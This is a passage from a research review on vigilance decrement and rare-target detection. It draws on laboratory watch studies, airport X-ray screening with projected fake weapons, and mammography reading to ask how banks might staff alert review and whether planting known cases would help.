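Mackworth tried several ways of preventing the decline. Volunteers who had a half-hour break between two half-hour sessions recovered fully, as Shalev reports. Others worked for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message. Waiting lowered their detection overall, but detection rose sharply when the message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Warning people to expect more signals at a particular time, when an aircraft would supposedly be in danger, made no difference. Feedback on their performance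 also reduced or removed the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of about 75 years of research.

Much shorter breaks can help too. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock while pressing a button whenever a light flashed. As time passed without interruptions, they detected fewer double steps and reacted more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both changes and took up about a tenth of the working time.

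### Why detection falls

One explanation, defended by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews in 2008, is that attention is a limited resource and watching uses it up faster than it recovers. Watching certainly takes effort. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a three-hour watch that raised people's levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a 40-minute watch during which reported fatigue rose by 120 percent. People also rate such tasks as more demanding than mental arithmetic.

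None of this shows that the effort causes the misses. In one experiment, puffs of scented air improved detection without making the task feel any less demanding or stressful. Mackworth's telephone message is even harder to explain by effort, because it raised detection sharply without giving anyone a rest.

The message's effect is easier to explain if watchers get bored and their minds wander, since any interruption could bring their attention back. If so, a more varied task should also help, and sometimes it does. Adams and colleagues had people monitor 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in detection, although the volunteers missed signals throughout. But when Jerison had people monitor three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal. Later work by Loeb and colleagues suggests that a little extra mental demand helps, but that more brings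 the decline back.

A third possibility is that watchers start out expecting too many signals and become stricter as they learn how rare the signals are. Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people at first reported signals more often than they occurred, then brought the number of reports closer to the number of signals, a pattern psychologists call probability matching.

A stricter criterion alone can produce a fall of the size that Mackworth found. Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 3 sees 12 double jumps among 1,800 steps in half an hour. With a fairly lenient criterion, the watcher presses the key about 19 times, for eight real jumps and 11 false alarms. If the watcher becomes just strict enough to press 12 times, about seven presses are right and five are wrong. The hit rate drops from 69% to 60%, even though the watcher can still tell the two kinds of step apart as well as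 before.

People also carry their expectations from one session to the next. Those who have trained on rare signals detect fewer when signals later become more common, at least at first. But learning how rare signals are can't be the whole explanation either, because people learn nothing about that during a half-hour break, and such a break still restored detection in Mackworth's test. Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory will explain the decrement and that several causes often operate together.

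### Lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion or looking away

False alarms should help to separate these causes. A watcher who is losing sensitivity will make fewer hits and more false alarms, while one who is growing stricter will make fewer of both. But Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that this test fails in most watches, because people make almost no false alarms to begin with and the rate has no room to fall.

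The formulas for d′ and c show how large the resulting error can be. If a watcher raises the cut-off by half a standard deviation, z(H) and z(F) should both fall by 0.5, which leaves d′ unchanged and raises c by 0.5. But if the measured false-alarm rate is already at its floor, z(F) cannot fall, and the same change looks like a loss of 0.5 in d′ and a rise of only 0.25 in c.

Researchers have disagreed about sensitivity since they began to measure it. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter without losing sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a different clock task, found that sensitivity fell. In 1977, Swets reviewed some 30 further studies and found that watchers consistently became stricter. A loss of sensitivity was unlikely in most tasks, but when sensitivity (d′) did fall reliably, it fell by around 20%.

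A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) reversed the emphasis, finding some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The average effect was 0.71. This figure is the change in sensitivity divided by the error in the comparison over time, so it can't be compared directly with the Hedges' g values for rare targets.

Thomson and colleagues then argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern tasks came from the lack of false alarms. They asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which are easy to reject. For another group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which led to enough false alarms to measure. Sensitivity fell in both groups when it was calculated from all the words. When the researchers compared only the four-legged animals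 with the other creatures, people still became stricter about responding, but their sensitivity did not change. Fraulini and colleagues objected to the argument's theory and methods, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it leaves out much of the earlier literature.

Looking away creates a different illusion, in which a watcher seems to become less perceptive and more cautious even though he judges the events he attends to just as before. A watcher who detects 84% of signals and makes false alarms on 2.3% of other events has a d′ of 3. If he later spends a fifth of the time thinking about something else, both rates fall by a fifth, to 67% and 1.8%, and the formulas give a d′ of about 2.5 and a higher criterion. This apparent loss of about 15% in d′ is most of the loss that Swets found in studies with a reliable drop.

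Researchers can look for such lapses by varying the strength of the signals. Someone who is paying attention should catch nearly all the strongest ones, so missing those suggests a lapse. One study using this method found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses late in the session. Another team applied it to data from a large study in which sensitivity had seemed to fall, and found evidence of lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate, whose own earlier experiment had found a small drop in sensitivity, accept that some measured losses are artefacts but think it would be wrong to dismiss them all. The evidence for a stricter criterion is therefore stronger than the evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

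### Pace and memory

The decline also depends on how quickly events arrive and whether people have to compare them with something they remember. Parasuraman tested both by playing sounds either 15 or 30 times a minute. Some people listened for a tone within a burst of noise, which didn't require remembering earlier sounds. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, but sensitivity fell only for the people who had to rely on memory at the faster pace.

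The results are more mixed in the meta-analysis by See and colleagues. The table shows the average loss of sensitivity, with the number of experimental conditions in brackets. "Sensory" tasks involve changes in physical properties such as brightness or loudness, and "symbolic" tasks involve letters, digits or similar material.

| Comparison | Material | Slow pace | Fast pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is present | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
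| Everything needed is present | Symbolic | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| With a remembered standard | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| With a remembered standard | Symbolic | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Pace made the clearest difference when people compared sounds or lights with a remembered standard. A statistical model predicted almost no loss there at the slowest pace and a loss of about 1.0 at the fastest. The symbolic tasks are closest to reading a bank file, but only four of their conditions used a slow pace, which is too few to conclude much about unhurried review. Most of these studies also have the same problem with false alarms, so the differences may partly reflect changes in criterion.

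Irregular timing makes this worse, because people can rest briefly between events that come at fixed intervals but have to watch all the time when they can't predict the next one. If the task is demanding enough, detection can fall within minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe a task in which pictures follow each other on a screen, most shown for 0.8 seconds and about a tenth for 1.12 seconds. People who have to pick out the longer ones get noticeably worse within three minutes.

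### Separating rarity from time

People on a long watch may miss signals because the signals are rare or because the watch is long. In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied how rare the signals were and tracked how performance changed over time. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds. The share of rows with one slightly larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were rarer, people made fewer hits and fewer false alarms. People became slightly stricter about reporting a larger disk as the session went on, especially when larger disks were rare, but their sensitivity (d′) did not change. In this experiment, rarity had a much bigger effect than the length of the watch.

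In Chan and Chan's (2022) *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, students watched 35 disks that kept changing colour and pressed a key when one turned green. Each target stayed green for about two seconds. Every student completed two 15-minute sessions that differed only in the number of targets, with 60 in one and 10 in the other. They missed a larger share of the targets in the 10-target session and responded more slowly to those they caught. Two standard explanations for the low-prevalence effect are that people end the search early or press "no" out of habit, but neither can account for this result because the task didn't allow either action.

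Boredom might still explain the misses, since less happens in a session with ten targets. To test this, the researchers had people look for green bars and vertical bars in the same session, with 60 of one and 10 of the other. People missed more of whichever kind was rarer, even though every session had 70 targets. In a further experiment, the researchers used occasional flashes to measure alertness and found no difference between sessions with frequent and rare targets. Rarity can evidently cause misses even when people are equally alert.

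This also suggests that giving watchers more to detect will not necessarily help them catch the rare signals that matter. Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, tested a similar idea from lifeguard training. People monitored 8 to 20 flickering disks for one that stayed faint for too long, and some also had to respond to an occasional red circle. The extra task narrowed the gap in detection between rare and common targets, but only because people missed more of the common ones. The red circles looked nothing like the real targets, unlike the planted cases that worked best for Becker and colleagues.

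### When the case waits for the reviewer

In these watches, the signal soon disappears, and someone who looks away from Mackworth's clock for a second can miss a double jump for good. A flagged transaction normally stays in the queue until a reviewer decides what to do with it, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can read the page again. The lapse slows the review but causes a miss only if the reviewer clears the case without having taken it in.

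Broadbent's 1971 review of the field supports this distinction, concluding that detection declines when signals are brief but not when they stay in view. This is only partly encouraging for review queues. A warning light that stays on gives the watcher repeated chances to notice it, whereas a reviewer usually decides each case once and moves on. If the reviewer clears a true case, nobody may look at it again.

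Looking away should therefore contribute less to the decrement in a queue, where cases wait for the reviewer. Learning that true cases are rare should still have its full effect, since reviewers learn this either way. The effect of pace depends on the job. A money-laundering investigator who spends ten minutes on each alert sees six an hour, compared with 30 sounds a minute in Parasuraman's faster condition. A reviewer who clears simple name matches in a few seconds each works much closer to the laboratory pace, but can still slow down.

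That freedom also makes breaks easier to take. A radar operator who rests needs someone else to watch the screen, but a reviewer can stop between cases without missing anything. Deadlines reduce this advantage. If an analyst working alone on Brazil's instant payments took the half-hour break that restored Mackworth's volunteers, every payment waiting when the break began would reach the 30-minute limit on daytime holds and be released.

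## Airport X-ray screening

Airport screeners work under much the same conditions as volunteers in the laboratory. Real weapons are extremely rare, and screeners have only seconds to decide about each bag in a steady stream. Software also inserts fake weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices them, which gives airports a source of evidence that banks mostly lack.

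### What a screener does

A screener looks at an image of each tray and either clears or rejects the tray. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* puts a typical search of an image at around six seconds. A rejected bag normally goes to a colleague, who searches it by hand and tests it for traces of explosive, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes.

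The machine colours objects by material. Food, cloth and most explosives appear orange, metals appear blue, and materials in between appear green, which screeners can usually treat as less threatening. But X-rays pass through most objects, so overlapping objects blend together in the image, and the machine colours the overlap by the average of their materials. An explosive lying across a metal object may therefore appear partly green. Screeners also reject some bags without seeing anything suspicious, because the contents overlap too much for them to be sure.

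*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that screeners at an international airport rejected 11% to 12% of bags. Many of these bags may have held something forbidden, such as a bottle of water, so the rate provides little information about weapons. The researchers describe real threats only as very infrequent. The average screener in one of their groups viewed about 13,000 images in 16 weeks. If one bag in 100,000 contained a real weapon, that screener would see one about every two years.

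### Newly trained officers

In a study published in 2013, Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screening officers from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) on five sets of bags. Hopkin explains in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that banned objects were plentiful in the fourth set but scarce in the other four. The officers detected more of them in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

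Training evidently does not protect people from the low-prevalence effect. The size of the effect is harder to judge because officers had practised on three sets before they reached the one with many targets. Practice might also explain part of the improvement in the fifth set, but the officers' criterion was lower there than in the first three sets, which fits a change in expectations better than a gain in skill.

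The effect can be large with realistic images. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers searched X-ray images of bags for guns and knives. They missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags contained one and 46% when 2% did.

### How long screeners can keep looking

EU rules limit continuous X-ray screening to 20 minutes, after which the screener takes a ten-minute break or does another job. Buser and colleagues could not trace the limit to any research on baggage screening. An airport security expert told them that it probably came from experiments on keeping watch for long periods. The American limit is 30 minutes, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, found its origin equally unclear. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says that many airports would find longer sessions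 practical.

Evidence from real shifts is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the Medline database but only four from real workplaces, including one of baggage screening by Buser and colleagues. The count leaves out an earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), who used an airport's records of fake weapons to track detection over sessions of up to 30 minutes.

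Meuter and Lacherez found that detection held steady when bags arrived slowly. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, the median pace, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. Over those 30 minutes, the share of fake weapons they missed rose from 6% to 13%.

Buser and colleagues tested longer sessions. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 in the study group could screen for up to an hour, while the 19 in the control group kept to the usual 20 minutes or so. Working in a quiet room near the checkpoint, the groups viewed more than 436,000 images over 18 weeks, the first two of which the researchers discarded. The average session lasted 35 minutes in the study group and 21 in the control group.

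Overall, screeners in the study group caught 85.5% of the fake weapons, and those in the control group caught 85.7%. Within the study group, the hit rate fell over time only when the pace was high. This table shows the size of the fall, calculated from the published coefficients. "Earlier" and "later" mean one standard deviation before and after the average time on task, and "slow" and "fast" mean one standard deviation below and above the average pace.

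| Pace | Hit rate earlier in the session | Hit rate later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| Fast | 87% | 81% |

The two-point drop at an average pace could be due to chance. The drop of about six points at a fast pace is close to the seven that Meuter and Lacherez found, so the pattern and its size are similar in the two studies.

The two studies differ on how much of the screening the decline affects. Meuter and Lacherez split their data at the median pace, so the decline applied to about half of the screening. At the other airport, only 15% of images came at a pace that Buser and colleagues counted as high. Screeners there averaged roughly seven images a minute, which would have been fast at the first airport. A limit on images per minute that suits one airport may therefore be wrong for another with different machines, bags or working conditions.

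Screeners in the study group could also stop whenever they felt tired, and they ended at least 129 sessions for their own reasons. The data from later minutes therefore come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue, which probably makes long sessions look safer than they would be if everyone had to finish the hour. Fifteen of these screeners answered a survey, and on average they said that the work became difficult after 39 minutes and that about 32 minutes would be ideal. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, and their evidence doesn't support a firmer recommendation.

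As a session went on, screeners decided faster and rejected fewer bags, especially at a high pace. Buser and colleagues think the screeners were saving effort, because people whose attention was running out should have become slower. In an earlier laboratory study, Ghylin and colleagues found a similar pattern among professional screeners over four hours, with hits, false alarms and response times all lower after the first hour. A bank could check its own records to see whether time per alert and the share of alerts escalated fall together during a shift.

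In the statistical model, differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rate as time on task, pace, time of day and stage of the study combined. An airport might catch more weapons by helping its weakest screeners than by shortening everyone's sessions.

### Fake weapons in real bags

These field studies depend on threat image projection (TIP), software that projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag. The screener has to respond as if the weapon were real. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners had 20 seconds to decide, mark the object and choose the type of threat. The system then showed them where the fake weapon was, and someone screened the bag again in case it also contained a real one.

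Airports can use TIP to measure performance, because the software records which images contain fake weapons. Becker and colleagues report that US screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training. But screeners may see too few fake weapons in a month to be judged fairly. Those in the study group saw an average of 287 in 16 weeks, or about 80 a month. At that number, the monthly result of a screener with a true hit rate of 86% could be eight points too high or too low by chance.

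Another limitation of TIP is that it records which bags a screener rejected but not which of those rejections were mistakes, so its records can't be used to separate skill from caution.

The TSA did much worse in an undercover Homeland Security test in 2015, failing to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* treats this as a miss rate for baggage screeners and suggests that the low-prevalence effect may be responsible. The test can't establish that, because it did not compare rare weapons with common ones. Testers may hide items more cleverly than the designers of a TIP library do, and a checkpoint can fail an undercover test at the body scanner without any mistake at the X-ray machine. Live Science also notes that people who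 have found one object often overlook a second, which may have contributed. Neither 5% nor 86% is a reliable estimate of the share of real weapons that screeners catch.

TIP also trains screeners by showing them weapons they would otherwise almost never encounter and giving them feedback on what they missed. Experiments suggest that such practice has limits. In a study by McCarley and colleagues, people who practised searching bags became better at recognising a target they were looking at, but no more likely to look at it in the first place. Some of the improvement was specific to the images they had practised on.

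The third use of fake weapons is to make weapons seem more common. Fake weapons appeared in about 2.2% of the images that the study group viewed, far more often than real ones. But volunteers in the 2007 experiment missed 46% of weapons at about the same prevalence. To raise the prevalence to 10%, the airport would have to show about 4.5 times as many fake weapons.

### Whether planted targets help people find real ones

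Only one remedy worked in Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments, and it also increased false alarms. In the middle of a long series of bags in which weapons were rare, they inserted a short block in which half the bags contained weapons and feedback followed every bag. The guns and knives in the block were different from those in the rest of the series, so the remedy did not depend on showing people the exact weapons they would later search for.

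Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets work as well when they are scattered through the series, as in TIP. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among misshapen Ls. Each student searched 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of these contained a T. In another part of the session, they searched the same number plus 50 extra displays with feedback. Half the students saw the extra displays in a single block, where half had a T. The others saw them scattered throughout, and all had a T, which raised the overall share of displays with a T from 10% to 25%.

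Both methods increased the detection of ordinary targets, with no reliable difference between them. Unlike in 2007, false alarms did not rise, possibly because a T is easy to confirm once someone looks at it, whereas a dark shape in a suitcase may remain ambiguous. Flagged transactions can also be ambiguous, so a bank reviewer who became more willing to escalate would probably send on more innocent customers too.

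The second experiment tested how similar the planted targets had to be to the real ones. People looked for both Ts and Os, each appearing in 10% of the ordinary displays. When all 50 planted targets were of one kind, people found more of that kind but no more of the other. When the planted targets were split 80–20, people found more of both kinds, with a larger increase for the more common one. Planting only Ts also lowered the share of all displays containing an O from 10% to 7.5%.

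Wolfe and colleagues similarly found in 2005 that people missed rarer kinds of target more often. They mixed three kinds so that about half of all displays contained a target. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%.

Becker and colleagues then tracked the eye movements of 32 people to find out why similarity matters. With planted targets, people failed to look at 12.5% of the real targets, compared with 17.8% without them. They looked first at items that resembled the more common planted target, but did not examine noticeably more items before answering "no". The share of targets they looked at but rejected did not reliably change. Neither of the two thresholds from the laboratory searches clearly moved in this experiment, although people took longer to answer "no" in the other three experiments.

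A fourth experiment, with 81 people, compared planted targets with and without feedback. Across both groups, the hit rate for the more commonly planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. For the other target, it rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Planting targets helped even without feedback, which suggests that it works mainly by making targets seem more common.

Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because people who received it were more accurate overall, at 75% compared with 68%. But the people in the feedback group may simply have been better searchers. Their advantage did not differ reliably between the part with planted targets and the part without them, where nobody received feedback.

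It is hard to establish whether TIP has the same benefit at airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved more at airports that had adopted it, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But TIP results in the United States are classified, and real weapons vary far more than two letters do. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than a second reader.

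### Planting cases in an alert queue

A bank could plant known crimes among its alerts in the same way. Suppose a queue of N flags has a yield of y, and the bank wants true cases, real and planted together, to make up a share t. If it adds k planted cases, then

(yN + k) / (N + k) = t

and therefore

k = N(t − y) / (1 − t)

In a queue of 1,000 flags with a real yield of 4%, adding 67 planted cases raises the yield that reviewers experience to 10% without changing the real one. At ten minutes each, the planted cases add about 11 hours to the 167 that the queue already requires, or almost 7%.

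The bank could instead spend those 11 hours reviewing 67 more ordinary flags. If 4% of them were true and reviewers caught 70% of those, they would find about two more crimes. The original queue contains 40 crimes, so planting would have to raise the hit rate from 70% to about 75% to find as many. In the two experiments by Becker and colleagues that give overall averages, hit rates rose by six and eight percentage points. But those experiments doubled the share of displays with a target from 20% to 40%, and the targets were letters. Planting compares better if the extra flags would come from below the bank's threshold, where a smaller share is usually true.

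Planted cases take more staff time if reviewers don't learn immediately that they were planted. At the Bank Policy Institute's average of 21 hours per SAR, one planted case that became a finished report would take longer than reviewing all 67. Airports avoid this by revealing the fake as soon as the screener responds. The bank would also have to watch for false alarms, since escalating one more percentage point of innocent flags would add about ten cases to the investigators' work.

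The variety of crimes is a bigger obstacle. If what matters is how often reviewers see each kind of crime, the bank can't fill its quota with the kind that is easiest to copy. If the 40 true cases were divided equally among five schemes, raising each scheme to 10% of the queue would take 920 planted cases and nearly double the work. Planting only suspicious cash deposits would be much easier, but it might train investigators to look at cash first and overlook an unusual loan.

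A bank with a very low yield may gain more from a few planted cases than a bank with a higher yield. GAO's community bank had nine reportable alerts among 7,000. It would need 768 planted cases a year to reach 10%, but 82 a year, or between one and two a week, would make true cases ten times as common. If detection followed the same logarithmic pattern as in the Airport Scanner game, that tenfold increase would improve detection more than moving another queue from 4% to 10%, a two-and-a-half-fold increase.

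The bank would still have to write 82 convincing files a year from nine real examples. Investigators who began to recognise the planted files could catch every one without getting better at finding real cases, and the bank would record an excellent hit rate.

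## Breast cancer screening

Reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays of women without symptoms, resembles bank review more closely than airport screening does. Readers set their own pace, the image stays on the screen until they decide, and almost none of the women have cancer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America. In England, where women attend every three years, the rate is nearly nine per 1,000.

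Researchers can also check the accuracy of these readers better than that of any other group in this reference. The readers are qualified experts, and in England each must read at least 5,000 cases a year. If they recall a woman for further tests, a biopsy can settle whether she has cancer. If they clear her by mistake, the cancer will often cause symptoms before her next appointment, and doctors will record it as an interval cancer. Some interval cancers only became visible after the screening, so their number gives a screening programme only an estimate of how many true cases its readers let through.

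### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, compared how often radiologists missed the same cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 from women with cancer and 50 from women who showed no sign of it for at least two more years. Over nine months, they added these, under invented names, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but they learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it. The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a session of about three hours.

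The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the test session. They wrongly recalled 20% of the healthy women in the clinic and 27% in the test, a difference that could be due to chance. All 15 cancers missed in the clinic were visible. In the test, seven were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

These averages give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the test, and a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the test. With only 50 cases of each kind, the difference in d′ could be chance. The stricter criterion in the clinic is harder to dismiss as chance, and it matches the results of the laboratory searches. But the radiologists' criterion rose by only 0.44, which is small for such a large change in the odds. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, the formula gives a rise of nearly 3 in the best criterion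 when prevalence drops from 50% to 1%.

Besides the rarity of cancer, the two settings differed in the consequences of a recall. A recall in the clinic frightens a patient and uses up appointments, whereas a recall in the test had neither effect. Radiologists could therefore be stricter about recalling patients in the clinic without trying less hard. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for real patients than in an experiment, but that argument doesn't rule out this explanation. The researchers could not remove the difference. Planting enough cancers to make them common in the clinic would have revealed the study to the radiologists, and recreating the clinic's low prevalence in a laboratory would have meant reading thousands of normal mammograms.

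The clinic's 30% miss rate is also imprecise. Only one radiologist read each planted case there, so the figure is based on 15 misses, and the true rate could plausibly be between 19% and 44%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* suggests that rarity may cause half of all misses in screening. That estimate attributes most of the difference between 30% and 12% to rarity, and it is based on fairly subtle cancers, some of which another radiologist had originally cleared.

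### Reading a batch from both ends

A much larger trial in England tested whether detection falls during a session. Two people read each batch of mammograms, which typically covers about 35 women. If both read in the same order and become less attentive as they go, both are tired when they reach the last women in the batch. If the second reader works backwards, that reader sees those women first, while still fresh.

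In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of reading order in the screening of 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned each batch of mammograms to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. The readers came from a pool of 360.

Reading in opposite orders made no detectable difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of the women whose scans were read in opposite orders and 0.87% of the women in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Older records had led the researchers to hope for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points, which is just outside that interval. The recall rates were 4.14% and 4.17%, respectively.

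As individual readers worked through a batch, the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% at the first case to 4.6% at the 40th, but they remained about as likely to find a cancer. Reading 40 cases takes 20 to 30 minutes. Detection in laboratory vigilance tasks usually declines over about the same time, so most of any similar decline should have shown up.

Many readers go straight on to another batch. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* follows the same readers through up to 200 cases, counting only a gap of at least 20 minutes as a break. It also includes interval cancers from the next three years, which the first analysis could not. Over the 200 cases, the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The recall rates start lower than in the first analysis because this one adjusts for the women's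 age and screening history and excludes the first case of each session. Neither the share of cancers caught nor d′ changed reliably, but readers' criterion for recall became stricter.

A small decline in detection is still possible. The researchers estimated that every five additional mammograms multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 190 mammograms, this compounds to about 7% fewer cancers detected, but anything from 20% fewer to 3% more would fit the data.

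In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) did find a decline across 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists in Norway. Radiologists picked out 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women at the tenth case and 3.6 at the 200th, a drop of about 10%. The researchers in England contrast this result with their own, but a 10% drop is well within the English range.

False positives in Norway fell from 5.4% to 3.9% over the same stretch. For every 1,000 women, a radiologist late in a batch raised 15 fewer false alarms and picked out 0.4 fewer cancers, or nearly 40 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed. This is worthwhile only if one reader missing a cancer is less than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss by one reader is less serious than missing the cancer altogether, because the other reader may still find it.

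The Norwegian figures have two weaknesses. They exclude interval cancers, so a cancer counts as missed only if the other radiologist found it. The order of the cases also wasn't random. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the first three cases of a batch but only 3.8 after the 66th, probably because colleagues had told them about suspicious images and they read those first. Backmann and colleagues left the first three cases out of the model behind the figures above, but weaker sorting of this kind later in the batch could still exaggerate the decline.

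#### What this means for the laboratory results

The readers became stricter, as most people do on a long watch, but they missed few if any more cancers as a result. Mackworth's results, applied directly to these readers, would have predicted a clear fall in detection within half an hour. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* gives several reasons for the difference. Readers can look at an image again and choose their own breaks, and they may care more about finding cancer than volunteers do about finding a double jump. English readers also recall women on slight evidence, so a somewhat stricter criterion mainly excludes women with minimal signs of cancer.

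The result does not extend to every kind of expert reading. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, reanalysed six experiments in which 8 to 22 people read 27 to 100 medical images. Backmann and colleagues summarise this kind of evidence as showing that sensitivity fell over sessions of 60 to 100 chest or bone images but not over 27 to 50 mammograms. In *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)*, English readers interpreted breast MRI scans, each of which has more images than a mammogram. Their overall accuracy tended to fall when a batch held more than 50 scans. A bank file with several months of transactions may be more like an MRI scan than a mammogram.

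If a bank's records showed reviewers speeding up and escalating fewer alerts during a shift, the bank could not conclude from this alone that the change was a problem. English readers changed in the same way with no measurable drop in the cancers they found. The bank would first need to check whether the cleared alerts were really false.

It is similarly hard to say how often reviewers should take breaks. English readers recalled 5% of women at the start of a day and 4.7% after a pause of 20 minutes or more, so a break partly reverses the fall in recalls. The researchers recommend letting readers work through up to 200 cases without interruption if they wish, since this spares healthy women unnecessary tests. That is good advice if cancer detection holds steady, though their wide interval leaves slight doubt about that.

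### What a second reader adds

Many European programmes have two people read every mammogram. In England, a third reader or a group decides when the two disagree, as they did for about 3.5% of the women in the trial. In Norway, the two readers discuss every case that either finds suspicious. Over that programme's first 20 years, 7% of examinations were discussed, 3.2% led to a recall because of the images, and 0.56% detected cancer. The second reader can catch cancers that the first misses, and the discussion removes many of the false alarms the two produce.

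In the Norwegian data, a single radiologist would have picked out about 87% of the cancers that a pair did. Radiologists gave 12,464 positive readings and 1,793 negative ones to women whose cancer the screening found. Each of these roughly 7,100 women had two readings, at least one of them positive, so in about a quarter of the cases only one of the two radiologists had noticed anything.

If the two radiologists' mistakes were unrelated, these numbers would mean that each catches about 86% of cancers and that both miss the same cancer only 2% of the time. The share that both miss is probably much larger. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the German programme detected only 70% to 72% of cancers despite double reading. Some of the undetected cancers will have grown after the screening, but others were probably hard for anyone to recognise. A second reader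 helps much less with cancers that look like normal tissue than with those the first reader missed through a lapse.

Double reading takes a lot of staff time, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tests whether planted cases would be a better use of it. In two experiments, mostly with students, pairs of people searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled their disagreements. In the alternative, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to planted targets with feedback, which raised the share of images with a target to 44%. The students knew about the planted images, as radiologists would have to.

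With planted cases, people caught more real targets but also raised more false alarms. In the first experiment, where the target was a letter T, there was weak evidence that sensitivity improved. In the second, people distinguished a blurred disc, standing for a tumour, from a sharp-edged one. False alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and sensitivity (d′) was about the same as with double reading. With planted cases, every reported target also had two chances of being confirmed by a later reviewer, which may have let through some of the extra false alarms. The researchers advised against trying planted cases in a clinic.

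The experiment was small, with seven pairs of searchers in each part, and the searchers were students rather than radiologists. But the result is consistent with signal detection theory. Planted cases encourage a reader to say "yes" more often, whereas a second reader adds another judgement of the same image. When targets are easy to confuse with harmless objects, the second judgement is more useful.

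### Software that marks and sorts mammograms

Software can mark suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check, or score the whole examination so that the programme can decide how many people should read it. Marks alone have not stopped radiologists from missing cancers when cancers are rare. The radiologists in the study by Evans and colleagues had marks from an older generation of software and still missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic.

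Newer software seems to help more, though much of the evidence comes from test sets with many cancers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes one such test in which software raised the share of cancers that readers caught from 83% to 86% and the share of healthy women they correctly cleared from 77% to 79%. A screening programme that cleared only 79% of healthy women would recall more than a fifth of them, so these readers were not behaving as they would at work.

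The best result for marks at normal prevalence comes from AI-STREAM, a study in Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.01 without it. The recall rate did not change significantly.

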